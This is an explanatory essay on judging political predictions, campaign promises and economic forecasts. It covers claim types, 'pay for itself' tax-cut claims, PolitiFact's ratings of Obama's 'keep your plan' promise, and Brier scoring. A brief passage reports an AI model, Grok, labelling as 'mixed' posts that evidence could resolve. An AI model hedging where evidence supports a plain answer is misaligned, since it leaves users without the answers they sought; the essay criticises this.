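# How AI assistants should judge political predictions, promises and economic forecasts

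## What is someone asking when they ask whether a political prediction is true?

Many people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to check what politicians say. This works best for statements about the past or present, such as a claim about last year's unemployment rate, because the evidence already exists. But politicians also make promises, forecast growth and warn of what will happen if the other side wins. People ask assistants whether these statements are true too, even though nobody can look that up yet.

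Users of the social network X often reply to a post with the stock phrase "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the network's assistant, answers in public, usually within seconds. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests on all sorts of topics from January and February 2026. Among the posts for which they recovered an answer, Grok rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%. Some requests were mockery, and a second AI model that sorted the requests for the researchers classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. People who ask in earnest want a verdict, such as "true", "false" or "half true". Whether any such verdict fits depends on what kind of statement the politician made.

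### Kinds of political statement

| Kind | What it is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | A statement about the past or present that existing evidence could settle | "Tax revenue rose last year." |
| Plain forecast, or prediction | A statement about an outcome that is not yet known | "The economy will grow by 3% next year." |
| Conditional forecast | A statement of what will happen if a government adopts a given policy or a given candidate wins | "If my opponent wins, your energy bill will double." |
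| Campaign promise, or pledge | A candidate's commitment to do something or bring something about if elected | "I will cut income tax in my first year." |
| Causal claim | A statement that one thing brings about another, or did so in the past | "The last tax cut created a million jobs." |
| Value judgement | A statement about what is good, fair or worth its price | "People deserve to keep more of what they earn." |

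Causal claims are hard to judge because they can look like plain facts. One can count the jobs that appeared after a tax cut, but to say that the cut created them, one has to estimate how many would have appeared without it, since that number can't be observed.

Real sentences usually fit more than one row of the table. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact met this problem when it tried to automate the search for checkable sentences in television subtitles. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes how the charity first defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked". That definition proved insufficient, so the charity moved to seven categories, including one for predictions. Volunteers then sorted sentences from four UK political programmes. Predictions made up 4.4% of the 4,080 sentences on which most volunteers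 agreed, or about a tenth of those that made any claim.

The volunteers had to pick a single category for each sentence, but a sentence can contain several kinds of claim. The guidance's own example of a prediction contains three. It reads, in part, "the IFS says that school funding will have fallen by 5%". Anyone can check whether the IFS (the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute in London) published that figure. The claim that funding will fall is a forecast. The sentence also contains a causal claim, that government policies are to blame. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) handles such cases better, since its annotators give each claim within a sentence its own type.

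Researchers also disagree on whether predictions count as factual claims. The guidelines in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024) include a "verifiable prediction about the future" among factual claims. *AFaCTA* (2024), a method for finding factual claims in political speech, puts pledges and predictions in one category of fact. But *CommunityFact* (2026), a test set for misinformation detection, has annotators mark predictions as not checkable. Much of this disagreement is about timing. A forecast with a number and a date can be checked once it "resolves", the forecasters' term for its outcome becoming known. Until then, a checker can examine only the grounds for it.

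### One campaign line, taken apart

Suppose a politician says, "My tax cut will pay for itself within five years." This invented line contains a promise (the speaker will cut taxes) and a conditional forecast (if the cut becomes law, the government will be no poorer for it). A causal claim connects the two. The Independent, writing about the 2017 US tax plan, gave the version that Republicans have long argued, that lower taxes encourage people to work and invest, and the tax on their extra income makes up for the lost revenue. The line also implies a value judgement, that a tax cut which costs nothing is worth having. A left-wing candidate who says that public childcare will pay for itself, because more parents will take jobs, has made a statement with the same parts.

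The prediction that a tax cut will "pay for itself" can be read in more than one way, and the answer can depend on the reading. Suppose the cut would cost the government $100 billion a year if nobody changed their behaviour, but extra growth brings back $20 billion in the first year, rising by $20 billion a year to $100 billion in the fifth. The cut breaks even in the fifth year, so the prediction is true if it refers to annual revenue. But over all five years the government has given up $500 billion and recovered $300 billion, which makes the prediction false if it refers to the total.

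The loosest reading is that revenue will be higher in five years than it is today, which ordinary growth nearly guarantees. The Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, projects federal revenue of $5.6 trillion for 2026 (CBO, 2026). If that grew by 4% a year, it would reach about $6.8 trillion in five years. A cut that lost $100 billion in the fifth year would still leave $6.7 trillion. The candidate could point to record revenue even though revenue would have been higher without the cut.

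Specialists can misread the wording too. When a panel of economists answered a question about the 2017 plan, two seemed to think it would pay for itself, but The Independent reported that both had misunderstood the question.

### What can be checked now

An assistant can start by finding out whether a written plan exists, which taxes it cuts, for how long, and what happens to spending. Economists want these details before they say much about a tax cut's effects. In 2012 the Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panel whether a cut in federal income tax rates would lead to higher GDP within five years. "Everything depends on which taxes are cut," wrote Kenneth Judd of Stanford. Robert Hall, also of Stanford, objected that you can't say anything about a tax cut without knowing what else happens to the budget.

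The same poll asked a question very close to the invented line, which was whether annual revenue would be higher within five years with the tax cut than without it. OK Policy's *That's a Laffer!*, a commentary from an Oklahoma think tank, reports that 28 of the 40 panellists disagreed, none agreed, and the rest were uncertain, had no opinion or did not vote. The panel had been far less negative on GDP, with 35% agreeing and another 35% uncertain. So an economist can believe that a tax cut helps growth and still doubt that it helps enough to cover its cost.

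The Kent A. Clark Center's later *Tax Cuts Extension* poll, which asked about a specific law, showed the same pattern. Of the 42 economists who answered, 39 agreed that making the 2017 tax cuts permanent would substantially increase deficits and debt. Four agreed that it would measurably raise growth, 20 disagreed and 17 were uncertain. David Autor of MIT said he knew of no US tax cut that had paid for itself, but added that this does not always make cutting taxes a bad idea. His comment separates the forecast from the value judgement, which answering only "false" would not do.

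An assistant can also check claims about official projections, as long as it distinguishes them from claims about what will happen. "The budget office projects X" is a factual claim that anyone can check by reading the document, while "X will happen" is a forecast. CBO projects that federal debt will reach 120% of GDP in 2036, and it will remain true that CBO projected this in 2026 even if the debt turns out higher or lower. The projection also assumes that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are, which people tend to leave out when they repeat the number.

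Projections also have dates. The Washington Examiner's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act will add $4.7 trillion to deficits* reports two CBO figures for the package of tax and spending changes that President Trump signed in July 2025. When the act passed, CBO expected it to add $3.4 trillion to deficits through 2034. By early 2026 the figure was $4.7 trillion through 2035. A politician who quotes either figure with its date and period quotes it correctly. The later figure bears directly on the claim that the act "pays for itself", because it includes the act's effects on the economy. CBO's director put the direct increase in deficits at $3.7 trillion and the added interest at $0.9 trillion. Those sum to $4.6 trillion, so on CBO's estimate the economic effects did not come close to covering the act's cost. That estimate also depends on causal claims. CBO (2026), a paper on the agency's methods,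 explains that CBO identified the main channels through which each provision would affect the economy and turned them into inputs for its models.

The remaining evidence comes from past tax cuts, and it is easy to assume that a cut caused any rise in revenue that followed it. An opinion piece in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, argues that revenue rose significantly after the Kennedy, Reagan, Bush and Trump cuts. OK Policy describes the economist Arthur Laffer drawing a similar conclusion from Oklahoma, where revenue rose after cuts in the mid-2000s. Revenue usually rises anyway, for the reason given earlier, so these observations do not show that the cuts paid for themselves. That requires comparing actual revenue with an estimate of revenue without the cut. For the 2017 law, Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expected extra growth to recover about a quarter of the $1.5 trillion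 cost, according to *Economists Agree Trump GOP Tax Plan Will Not Substantially Boost Economy*, a compilation by Americans for Tax Fairness, an advocacy group that opposed the law. The starting tax rate matters too. Anil Kashyap, an economist quoted by Chicago Booth, allowed that a cut from rates above 90% might pay for itself, but not one in recent times.

Nobody can check now how the economy will grow over the next five years or how much tax it will yield, and waiting helps only partly. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* describes four scenarios in which the economy departs from the agency's forecast, and each adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to the deficits of 2027 to 2036. Surprises of that size, from causes unrelated to taxes, could hide the effect of a modest tax cut or be mistaken for it. A plain revenue forecast can be checked when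 the figures come out, but a forecast that revenue will be "higher than it would have been" still requires an estimate of what revenue would have been without the cut. If the cut never becomes law, that conditional forecast can't be tested.

### Four questions about a promise

Someone who asks whether it is "true" that a candidate will cut taxes may want to know any of four things. One is whether the candidate promised to, which is a factual claim that can be checked in a speech or manifesto. Full Fact's scheme lists "The party promised free childcare" as a checkable claim, even though the childcare itself is still in the future.

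Someone may also be asking whether the candidate means what they said. Nobody can observe an intention, but a draft bill, a past vote or a costing can be evidence about it, and so can the absence of one.

Someone may also be asking whether the speaker has the power to do what they promise. A US president cannot change income tax rates without Congress, whereas a British government with a secure majority can usually change them. One sentence in Full Fact's data reports that the Brexit secretary said he would guarantee free movement of bankers. A recording could confirm that he said so, but free movement in both directions would also have needed the European Union's consent.

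The last question is whether the measure would do what the candidate expects, which for the tax cut is the conditional forecast again. A candidate may fully keep a promise to cut taxes and still be wrong about the revenue. A short answer misleads most easily here. An assistant that finds the speech and replies "true" has answered the first question, but the reader may think it has answered the last.

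### Calibration, hedging and abstention

An assistant can give a probability to a prediction that has not yet resolved. A set of such probabilities can be judged by its calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match how often the predictions come true. If an assistant gives each of twenty predictions a 70% chance, it is well calibrated if 14 come true, overconfident if only 10 do, and too cautious if 19 do. A single outcome is weak evidence of calibration, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, commonly with the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between probabilities and outcomes.

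Hedging is wording that expresses uncertainty or adds caveats. A hedge like "It may or may not pay for itself" gives the reader no information, but "Probably not, unless the cut starts from a very high rate" shows which way the evidence leans and what would change the answer. Abstention means declining to give a verdict or a probability. An assistant that abstains may stop there or go on to describe the plan, CBO's projection and the record of earlier cuts.

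Caution makes an answer less useful when the evidence would have supported a plain one. Wack and Warren had a rival assistant, Perplexity, re-examine a sample of posts. Perplexity could resolve 167 of the posts that Grok had called mixed, and it judged 100 of those accurate. A label such as "mixed" may therefore reflect the assistant as much as the evidence, although the comparison cannot establish which assistant was right.

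### How many people ask

About half of US adults now use chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about those elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That is roughly 20 million people. Of these, 71% were checking things they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026).

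Scotland looks similar. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people in the week before that year's Scottish Parliament election. Around one in ten had used a chatbot to research parties and candidates or to fact-check political claims, and 7% had used one to help decide their vote.

These surveys do not separate questions about facts from questions about predictions, so we don't know how many people ask about forecasts and promises. Full Fact's figure of one-tenth comes from British television a decade ago and is only a rough guide. Even a small share matters, because so many of the answers come from the same few models. A columnist who treats one party's forecasts more gently than the other's reaches only that column's readers, but a widely used model with the same bias would repeat it in millions of private conversations, where no one person sees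 enough of the answers to notice.

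## Can fact-checkers rate a prediction before the outcome is known?

PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that journalists at a Florida newspaper launched in 2007, rates politicians' statements on a scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", including some about the future. Scholars disagree about whether it should rate those. Much of their argument is about evidence, but some of it is about the older question of whether a statement about the future can be true before the event.

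### Is a prediction true before it comes true?

Aristotle raised the problem in *On Interpretation* with the example of a sea battle. Suppose someone says today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. If the statement is already true, it seems that nothing the admirals do tonight can stop the battle, because if they called it off, the statement would not have been true. If it is already false, it seems that nothing they do can cause a battle. The same reasoning works for any statement about the future, so everything would happen by necessity and nobody would have any reason to deliberate, which Aristotle found absurd.

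On the traditional reading, which some scholars dispute, Aristotle avoided fatalism by denying that "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is true or false today. There will certainly either be a battle or not be one, but it is not yet true that there will be, or that there won't. In the twentieth century, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz built a logic in which such statements take a third value, between true and false. If this is right, a fact-checker who calls an open prediction "true" or "false" is always wrong, however good the evidence. The checker can at most report how likely the event is.

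Other philosophers, following the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, hold that the statement is already true or false, but that people can't find out which. They deny that a battle is unavoidable just because the statement predicting it is true. If the admirals fight tomorrow, their fighting makes today's statement true, but if they had called the battle off, the statement would have been false all along. On this view, a fact-checker who rates the statement true today may be right, though usually by guessing. If no battle takes place, the rating was wrong from the start.

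John MacFarlane's "Future Contingents and Relative Truth" (2003) tries to keep what is plausible in both positions. It seems wrong to call the statement true today, while the admirals are undecided, but if the ships fight tomorrow, it will seem right to say that the speaker spoke truly. MacFarlane allows for this by making truth depend on when someone assesses a statement, as well as on when the speaker made it. The same remark is neither true nor false when assessed today, but true when assessed tomorrow if the battle happens. On this view, a fact-checker's verdict needs a date, and a checker who said "true" too early has to withdraw it if the battle does not happen.

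The choice between these views matters less for giving a verdict today than for deciding what to do with that verdict once the outcome is known. On every view, nobody can yet show that an open political prediction is true, but evidence can show that the predicted event is more or less likely.

### Fact-checkers' rules and practice

The large American fact-checkers say they don't check predictions. Around the 2018 midterm elections, a student fellow at RJI, a journalism institute at the University of Missouri, interviewed fact-checkers from PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Washington Post about how they choose claims. The fellow concluded, "Opinions don't work. Neither do predictions." WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, reported the same after hearing from Bill Adair, PolitiFact's founder.

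PolitiFact's written principles are looser. According to Adair (2013), staff ask whether a statement is "rooted in a fact that is verifiable", and they do not check opinions. The principles do not mention predictions, but this wording allows staff to check many of them, because a forecast can be rooted in verifiable facts such as the text of a bill or a published budget projection.

During Britain's 2017 general election campaign, Channel 4's FactCheck checked predictions far more often than the BBC's Reality Check did. Full Fact, another British fact-checker, has a claim category for predictions and ends its checks with a written conclusion instead of a rating label. FactCheck.org has no rating scale either, and its co-founder, Brooks Jackson, has criticised "inflexible rating systems" as too subjective. Adair recalled this criticism in Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022) and partly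 agreed, writing that reducing a complex check to "Half True" is subjective but serves readers who will not read a thousand words. A written conclusion has an advantage with predictions because a fact-checker can write "likely, if employers behave as they have in the past", which none of PolitiFact's six labels can express.

PolitiFact does rate predictions. In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, Nieminen and Sankari (2021) compared a random sample of 858 checks from 2007 to 2019 with a list of criteria. The list included fifteen kinds of statement that they consider uncheckable, among them claims about the future, opinions and vague claims. PolitiFact had rated statements of these kinds in 92 of the checks (11%). Nieminen and Sankari do not report how many of the 92 were predictions, but one frequent pattern was rating claims about what would happen if a policy went ahead, usually based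 on estimates or expert opinion. Their examples, from both parties, include Republican governor Bobby Jindal's claim that unemployment measures in the 2009 stimulus would cost Louisiana money, and President Obama's claim that the health care bill would cut the deficit by over $1 trillion.

Their third example is from 2012, when Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate, said that Pakistan would overtake Britain in nuclear warheads in the near future. PolitiFact consulted experts, who agreed that this could happen, and rated the claim "Mostly True". PolitiFact defines that label as accurate but needing clarification or additional information, while the experts had said only that the claim was plausible. Romney also gave no date, so there was no day by which his forecast had to come true.

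Nieminen and Sankari give two reasons for calling predictions uncheckable. The first is that a statement is true only if it corresponds to some fact, and for a prediction "there is no reality the claim could yet correspond to". This is close to the traditional reading of Aristotle, and they accept that a different theory of truth could lead to different criteria. The second reason is about what people can know, since even a very good estimate can turn out wrong. If applied strictly, it would also exclude many claims about the past that rest on estimates, including any claim about how many jobs a tax cut created.

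They object to rating predictions as true or false, but they accept checks that only confirm that an estimate exists or that describe what a proposal contains. They also think it reasonable to report projections when a politician makes a forecast. They suggest that a separate category for uncheckable claims might help, because a checker could then discuss the evidence without having to choose between "true" and "false".

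### The dispute over rating predictions

Uscinski and Butler started the academic dispute with *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013). They criticised several of fact-checkers' practices, including giving one rating to a statement that contains several claims, calling predictions accurate or inaccurate before the event, and checking disputed causal claims. They traced these practices to the assumption that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for genuine political debate. They argued that a fact-checker who assumes this will see a politician who disagrees as lying to some degree.

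If economists disagree about what a tax cut will do, a fact-checker who rates a politician's forecast "False" presents one side of the disagreement as settled. That is a good reason to avoid the label, but a weaker reason to avoid checking forecasts at all, because a checker can still lay out the competing estimates and say which has more support. If fact-checkers gave up every claim that depends on an estimate of cause and effect, they would have little to say about economic policy, where voters arguably need the most help.

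Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the critics' own sample had the selection effects they complained about, because they had drawn examples from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent.

The complaint about the sample affects estimates of how common the practice is, but not whether rating predictions is sound. Nieminen and Sankari's later study largely answers it, because they sampled at random from one of the best-established fact-checkers and still found ratings of predictions. Their 11% covers every kind of uncheckable claim, so the share of predictions was smaller. Deciding whether a claim was uncheckable also took some judgement, and their two coders agreed only moderately well.

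Another defence of fact-checkers is that they reach consistent verdicts. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) replied to Amazeen that shared political biases could explain this agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. Uscinski also argued that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future.

Agreement between fact-checkers is stronger evidence that a rating is correct when they reached it independently. Suppose two fact-checkers can answer only "true" or "false", each rates 70% of claims correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 58% of claims, and when they agree they will be right about 84% of the time. If both instead repeat the same budget forecast, which is right 70% of the time, they will agree on every claim but still be right only 70% of the time.

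Uscinski is correct that agreement among fact-checkers does not prove accuracy, but shared bias is only one possible cause of agreement. Shared sources could also produce it, and they are a likely problem with predictions in particular, since reporters checking a claim about next year's deficit will tend to call the same few institutes. Shared bias also remains only a possibility until someone tests it, for instance by comparing how fact-checkers with different political leanings rate the same forecasts.

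How much fact-checkers agree depends on the claims and on how one counts agreement. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* lists 53 claims from campaign advertisements in 2008 and 97 from 2012. Different combinations of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Washington Post had checked them, and agreement ranged from 95% to 100%. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that PolitiFact and the Post had both checked only one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less in the range of "Half True" and "Mostly False".

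Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared 749 matching claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes and found only one conflicting verdict after adjusting for minor differences in rating. That adjustment may remove some of the disagreement Lim noticed, since a gap between neighbouring labels is a minor difference. Lee and colleagues also found that ratings sometimes differed because the sites had checked a claim at different times, and timing is bound to matter for forecasts.

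None of these figures separates predictions from other claims, so they don't show how well fact-checkers agree about predictions. In *The promise and pitfalls of fact-checking in 2022* (2024), Amazeen still held that several studies show high consistency when fact-checkers examine the same claims, but she acknowledged that bad fact-checks exist and called for better-designed studies.

Once a prediction's outcome is known, anyone can compare the early ratings with it, though neither side did so in this exchange. The best-known case is a promise about health insurance.

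### "If you like your health care plan, you can keep it"

Barack Obama made this promise many times, as a candidate and then as president, to reassure people that health care reform would not change their existing insurance. PolitiFact judged versions of it five times in five years.

| Date | What Obama had said | Result | What PolitiFact mainly assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | People who like their plan can keep it | True | Whether this described the campaign's proposal |
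| August 2009 | The same | Half True | What employers would probably do under the draft bills |
| September 2009 | Nothing in the plan requires anyone to change coverage or doctor | True | What the proposal would compel people to do |
| June 2012 | Everyone who already has insurance will keep it | Half True | Projections for the law, and how often people lose plans anyway |
| December 2013 | People who like their plan can keep it | Lie of the Year | What had happened, and how Obama had defended the promise |

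The 2008 check followed a debate between the presidential candidates. Holan (2008), in *Obama’s plan expands existing system*, rated Obama's claim "True" because he was "accurately describing his health care plan", which would build on the existing system. That was a factual claim, which even Nieminen and Sankari would let a fact-checker rate. But Holan also wrote that people who wanted to keep their insurance "should be able to do that", which was a forecast about a plan that did not yet exist as a bill. Holan was more careful about cost savings, writing that it "remains to be seen" whether the plan could achieve them. A reader who saw only the quotation with "True" beside it would probably have thought the rating covered the forecast.

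By the following summer Congress had produced detailed bills. Holan (2009), in *Barack Obama promises you can keep your health insurance*, focused on a question from the journalist Jake Tapper about the bills' "public option", a government-run insurance plan that might be cheaper than private ones. If employers moved their staff onto it, those workers would lose plans they liked. Obama replied that the government would not make anyone change, which is a narrower promise than the slogan. An analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation expected employers to change or drop coverage, while supporters of reform pointed out that employers already did this. Holan thought at least some workers would probably lose their plans, especially at small businesses, and called the promise "too pat".

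A month later Obama told Congress, more precisely, that nothing in the plan would "require you or your employer to change" coverage or doctor. PolitiFact rated that True. The wording had changed more than the evidence since August. Obama was now describing what the law would compel rather than what would happen to people, which made his claim much easier to defend.

In 2012, after the Supreme Court upheld the law, Obama returned to the broad version. Jacobson (2012), in *Barack Obama says that under his health care law*, assessed it using projections. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to leave 3 to 5 million fewer people with insurance through an employer in each year from 2019 to 2022. Other estimates varied widely. The Lewin Group, a consultancy, expected a fall of about 3 million, while the RAND Corporation, a research institute, expected a rise of about 4 million. Jacobson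 nevertheless described the Congressional Budget Office's estimate as broadly in line with the others. Jacobson also noted that just over 14% of Americans had switched insurance in 2007, before the law existed. The rating stayed at Half True because Obama had made keeping one's insurance sound guaranteed.

In October 2013 insurers began sending cancellation letters. The law's "grandfather" clause let existing plans continue only if they hardly changed, and insurers cancelled many plans that neither qualified nor met the new standards. Holan (2013) writes in *Lie of the Year* that the administration first blamed the insurers. Obama then claimed he had always said people could keep a plan "if it hasn't changed since the law passed". PolitiFact counted 37 times he had left out that condition, and rated the new version "Pants on Fire". Obama apologised on 7 November, and the Lie of the Year award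 followed in December.

Analysts estimated that about 4 million of some 262 million insured people received cancellation letters. That is less than 2%, so the letters did not break the promise for most people. But the dispute was about people who bought their own insurance, and PolitiFact estimated that there were only about 15 million of them. If nearly all the letters went to this group, about a quarter of its members received one. Someone who asked in 2008 whether most people would keep their plans therefore needed a different answer from someone who asked about a plan they bought themselves, and no single rating of the slogan could have given both.

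In its two Half True ratings, PolitiFact was right that the promise was too sweeping, but partly for the wrong reasons, and it didn't identify how the promise would fail. The 2009 check dealt mostly with the public option, which Congress later dropped. The 2012 check relied mostly on projections of how many people would have insurance through an employer. Those figures would not show when someone lost one policy and bought another, as many recipients of the letters had to do.

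### Rating a statement on what was known at the time

PolitiFact can defend the early ratings with its own rule that rulings depend on "when a statement was made and on the information available at that time". It had already published the same sentence for its Florida site in February 2011, so it didn't invent the rule for the occasion. The rule is fair to speakers, who can't be expected to know the future, and it means PolitiFact doesn't have to revise old checks when something unexpected happens later.

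The rule also changes what a rating means. "True" now means that the statement fitted the evidence at the time, which can remain correct even if the prediction fails. Most readers will assume it means the prediction itself is true. *PolitiFact's 2013 Lie of the Year Was Half True in 2012*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, mocked the change from partly true to Lie of the Year. The earlier ratings judged a proposal and its likely effects, while the award judged a result. That explains some of the contradiction, but readers could not see the difference from the labels.

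Critics on the left were unhappy too. *The most interesting reactions to the 2013 Lie of the Year* (Holan and Bowers, 2013) quotes Joan McCarter of the website Daily Kos, who asked what had changed in the past year apart from a media frenzy. The law's text had not changed, but insurers were now cancelling policies, which is the evidence that matters when judging a prediction.

The more serious criticism is that some ratings were weak even given what was known at the time. The conservative health-policy writer Avik Roy argues this in *PolitiFact Tries To Hide That It Rated 'Keep Your Health Plan' Promise*. He points out that Obama's 2008 proposal already included major new rules for insurers, such as a ban on charging sick people more. Anyone could have asked then what would happen to plans that broke those rules, but the 2008 check did not address this. Roy goes too far in claiming that no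 key fact changed afterwards, because the number of plans that would disappear depended heavily on how strict the grandfather rules were, and the administration announced those only in June 2010.

A checker who followed the timing rule strictly could have given the promise a lower rating in 2012 without hindsight, because evidence against it had been public for two years. When Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, announced the rules, she acknowledged that some plans would go away. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quotes her explaining that a plan would lose its protection if the insurer or employer made dramatic changes to it. Jacobson's 2012 check does not discuss this.

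The word "lie" is also a problem because a lie requires an intention to deceive, and a failed prediction is not evidence of one. Nieminen and Sankari note that PolitiFact uses the award for the most egregious falsehood of the year and does not claim to prove intent. There was some evidence of what the administration knew. Sebelius's remarks show that it expected some plans to end, and Obama went on repeating the slogan during the 2012 campaign. He said afterwards that the intention had been to keep the promise and that the grandfather clause had proved "insufficient".

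Roy complains more broadly that PolitiFact does "prediction-checking" and calls it fact-checking. A column for Bloomberg View goes further and treats predictions as opinions about the future. That seems wrong for forecasts with a number and a date, since, unlike opinions, they eventually turn out true or false.

Fact-checkers can handle predictions badly, as a case from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows. In March 2020 President Trump predicted "suicides by the thousands" if the economy stayed shut, and suggested that they could outnumber deaths from the virus. The Associated Press called this baseless and wrote that there was "no evidence that suicides will rise dramatically". *Future, Not Fact! AP Fact Checkers Trash Trump for PREDICTING Suicide Increase* (2020), published by the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, compared the check with a Reuters report from ten days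 later. Reuters cited research led by Aaron Reeves of Oxford University, which found that suicide rates rise by about 1% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. Reeves thought that 20,000 additional deaths were possible.

The AP's mistake was to overstate a claim about existing research, so it doesn't support NewsBusters' conclusion that nobody can fact-check the future. The AP wrote "There is no evidence", but its own expert had said only that a rise in suicides was "not a foregone conclusion", which is compatible with a rise being quite likely. The AP did better on the outcome, since official death records later showed slightly fewer US suicides in 2020 than in 2019, and COVID-19 killed several times as many people. A checker can describe the evidence badly and still lean toward the right outcome, so it helps to keep a dated account of the evidence separate from the record of what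 happened. PolitiFact already does something like this for campaign promises, tracking their progress on a separate meter.

Fact-checkers can also use the outcomes of old predictions as evidence when judging new ones. In July 2019 Joe Biden, then running for president, proposed a public option and told voters in Iowa, "If you have private insurance, you can keep it." Greenberg (2019), writing for PolitiFact, called the phrase risky and recalled that Obama's version had been wrong for millions of people who bought their own coverage. Biden's plan was different, so the earlier failure could not show that his promise would also fail. But it did give fact-checkers a reason to ask the campaign what would happen to people whose insurer or employer dropped their plan.

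## How are forecasts scored, and how well have political experts done?

A single missed forecast could be bad luck, so it doesn't show whether a forecaster is good or bad. A hundred forecasts are usually enough to tell, provided that each had a number and a clear outcome.

### The Brier score

The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by always saying 50%.

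Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier scores by exaggerating. Let p be the probability a forecaster really believes and q the one they state. They believe the event will happen with probability p, so they expect a score of:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecast q does not affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Without the squaring, the rule would not be proper, because someone who believes 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and a better score, 0.30, for claiming to be certain.

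Suppose two forecasters answer many questions on which the real chance is always 70%. One says 70%, and the other says 90% to sound decisive. When the event happens, the bold forecaster gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.09, and so will probably win on any single question. But when the event doesn't happen, the bold forecaster scores 0.81 against 0.49. In the long run, the bold forecaster averages 0.25 and the honest one 0.21. After 100 unrelated questions, the honest forecaster will be ahead about 98% of the time. An audience that judges pundits by their latest call will therefore tend to pick the worse forecaster.

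Identifying forecasters with real skill takes many questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise that organisers with enough resources start with thousands of forecasters and at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, then pick the top 2% of forecasters. The forecasters also have to answer the same questions, because anyone can get a good score on easy ones.

### Calibration and resolution

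Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. Suppose one in five bills introduced in a parliament becomes law. A forecaster who gives every bill a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which bills are more likely to pass. A second forecaster gives 20 bills out of 100 an 80% chance, and 16 of them pass, and gives the other 80 a 5% chance, and 4 of them pass. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but also has resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The second forecaster's Brier score is 0.07, better than the first's 0.16.

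The difference between those scores comes entirely from resolution. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard formula, in which the Brier score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how variable the events are. For the bills, both forecasters have a calibration error of zero and a variability term of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Resolution is zero for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second.

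An AI assistant could score well on calibration by answering every question about a campaign promise with the overall rate at which politicians keep promises. That would not help a voter who wants to know about a particular promise. But a forecaster needs a good reason to depart from this base rate, since many experts have done worse than similarly simple rules.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

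The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts' forecasts for nearly twenty years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 forecasts from 284 experts. They included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and they agreed to take part only after Tetlock promised them anonymity. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, most questions offered three outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the experts divided ten points among them.

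Tetlock compared the experts with a "dart-throwing chimpanzee" that gave every outcome the same chance. The average expert did only slightly better than the chimpanzee, and slightly worse than simply assuming that recent trends would continue. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Experts did no better when they had more experience or were forecasting in their own field. Tetlock also tested undergraduates at Berkeley, and Collins points out that they did far worse than the experts, so the study doesn't prove that experts know nothing, though people often retell it that way.

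Tetlock found that the experts were overconfident, which probably explains part of why they barely beat chance despite knowing so much. Someone who is 90% confident in their answer to every yes-or-no question and right 60% of the time knows something, but their Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that comparing the experts with random guessing was unfair to them, because the questions were hard and the three options prevented the random guesses from being absurd. Collins accepts this but notes that the experts also did poorly against the trend rule, which is a fairer comparison. A better excuse is that the experts had nothing at stake in the survey, so many may have answered without much thought.

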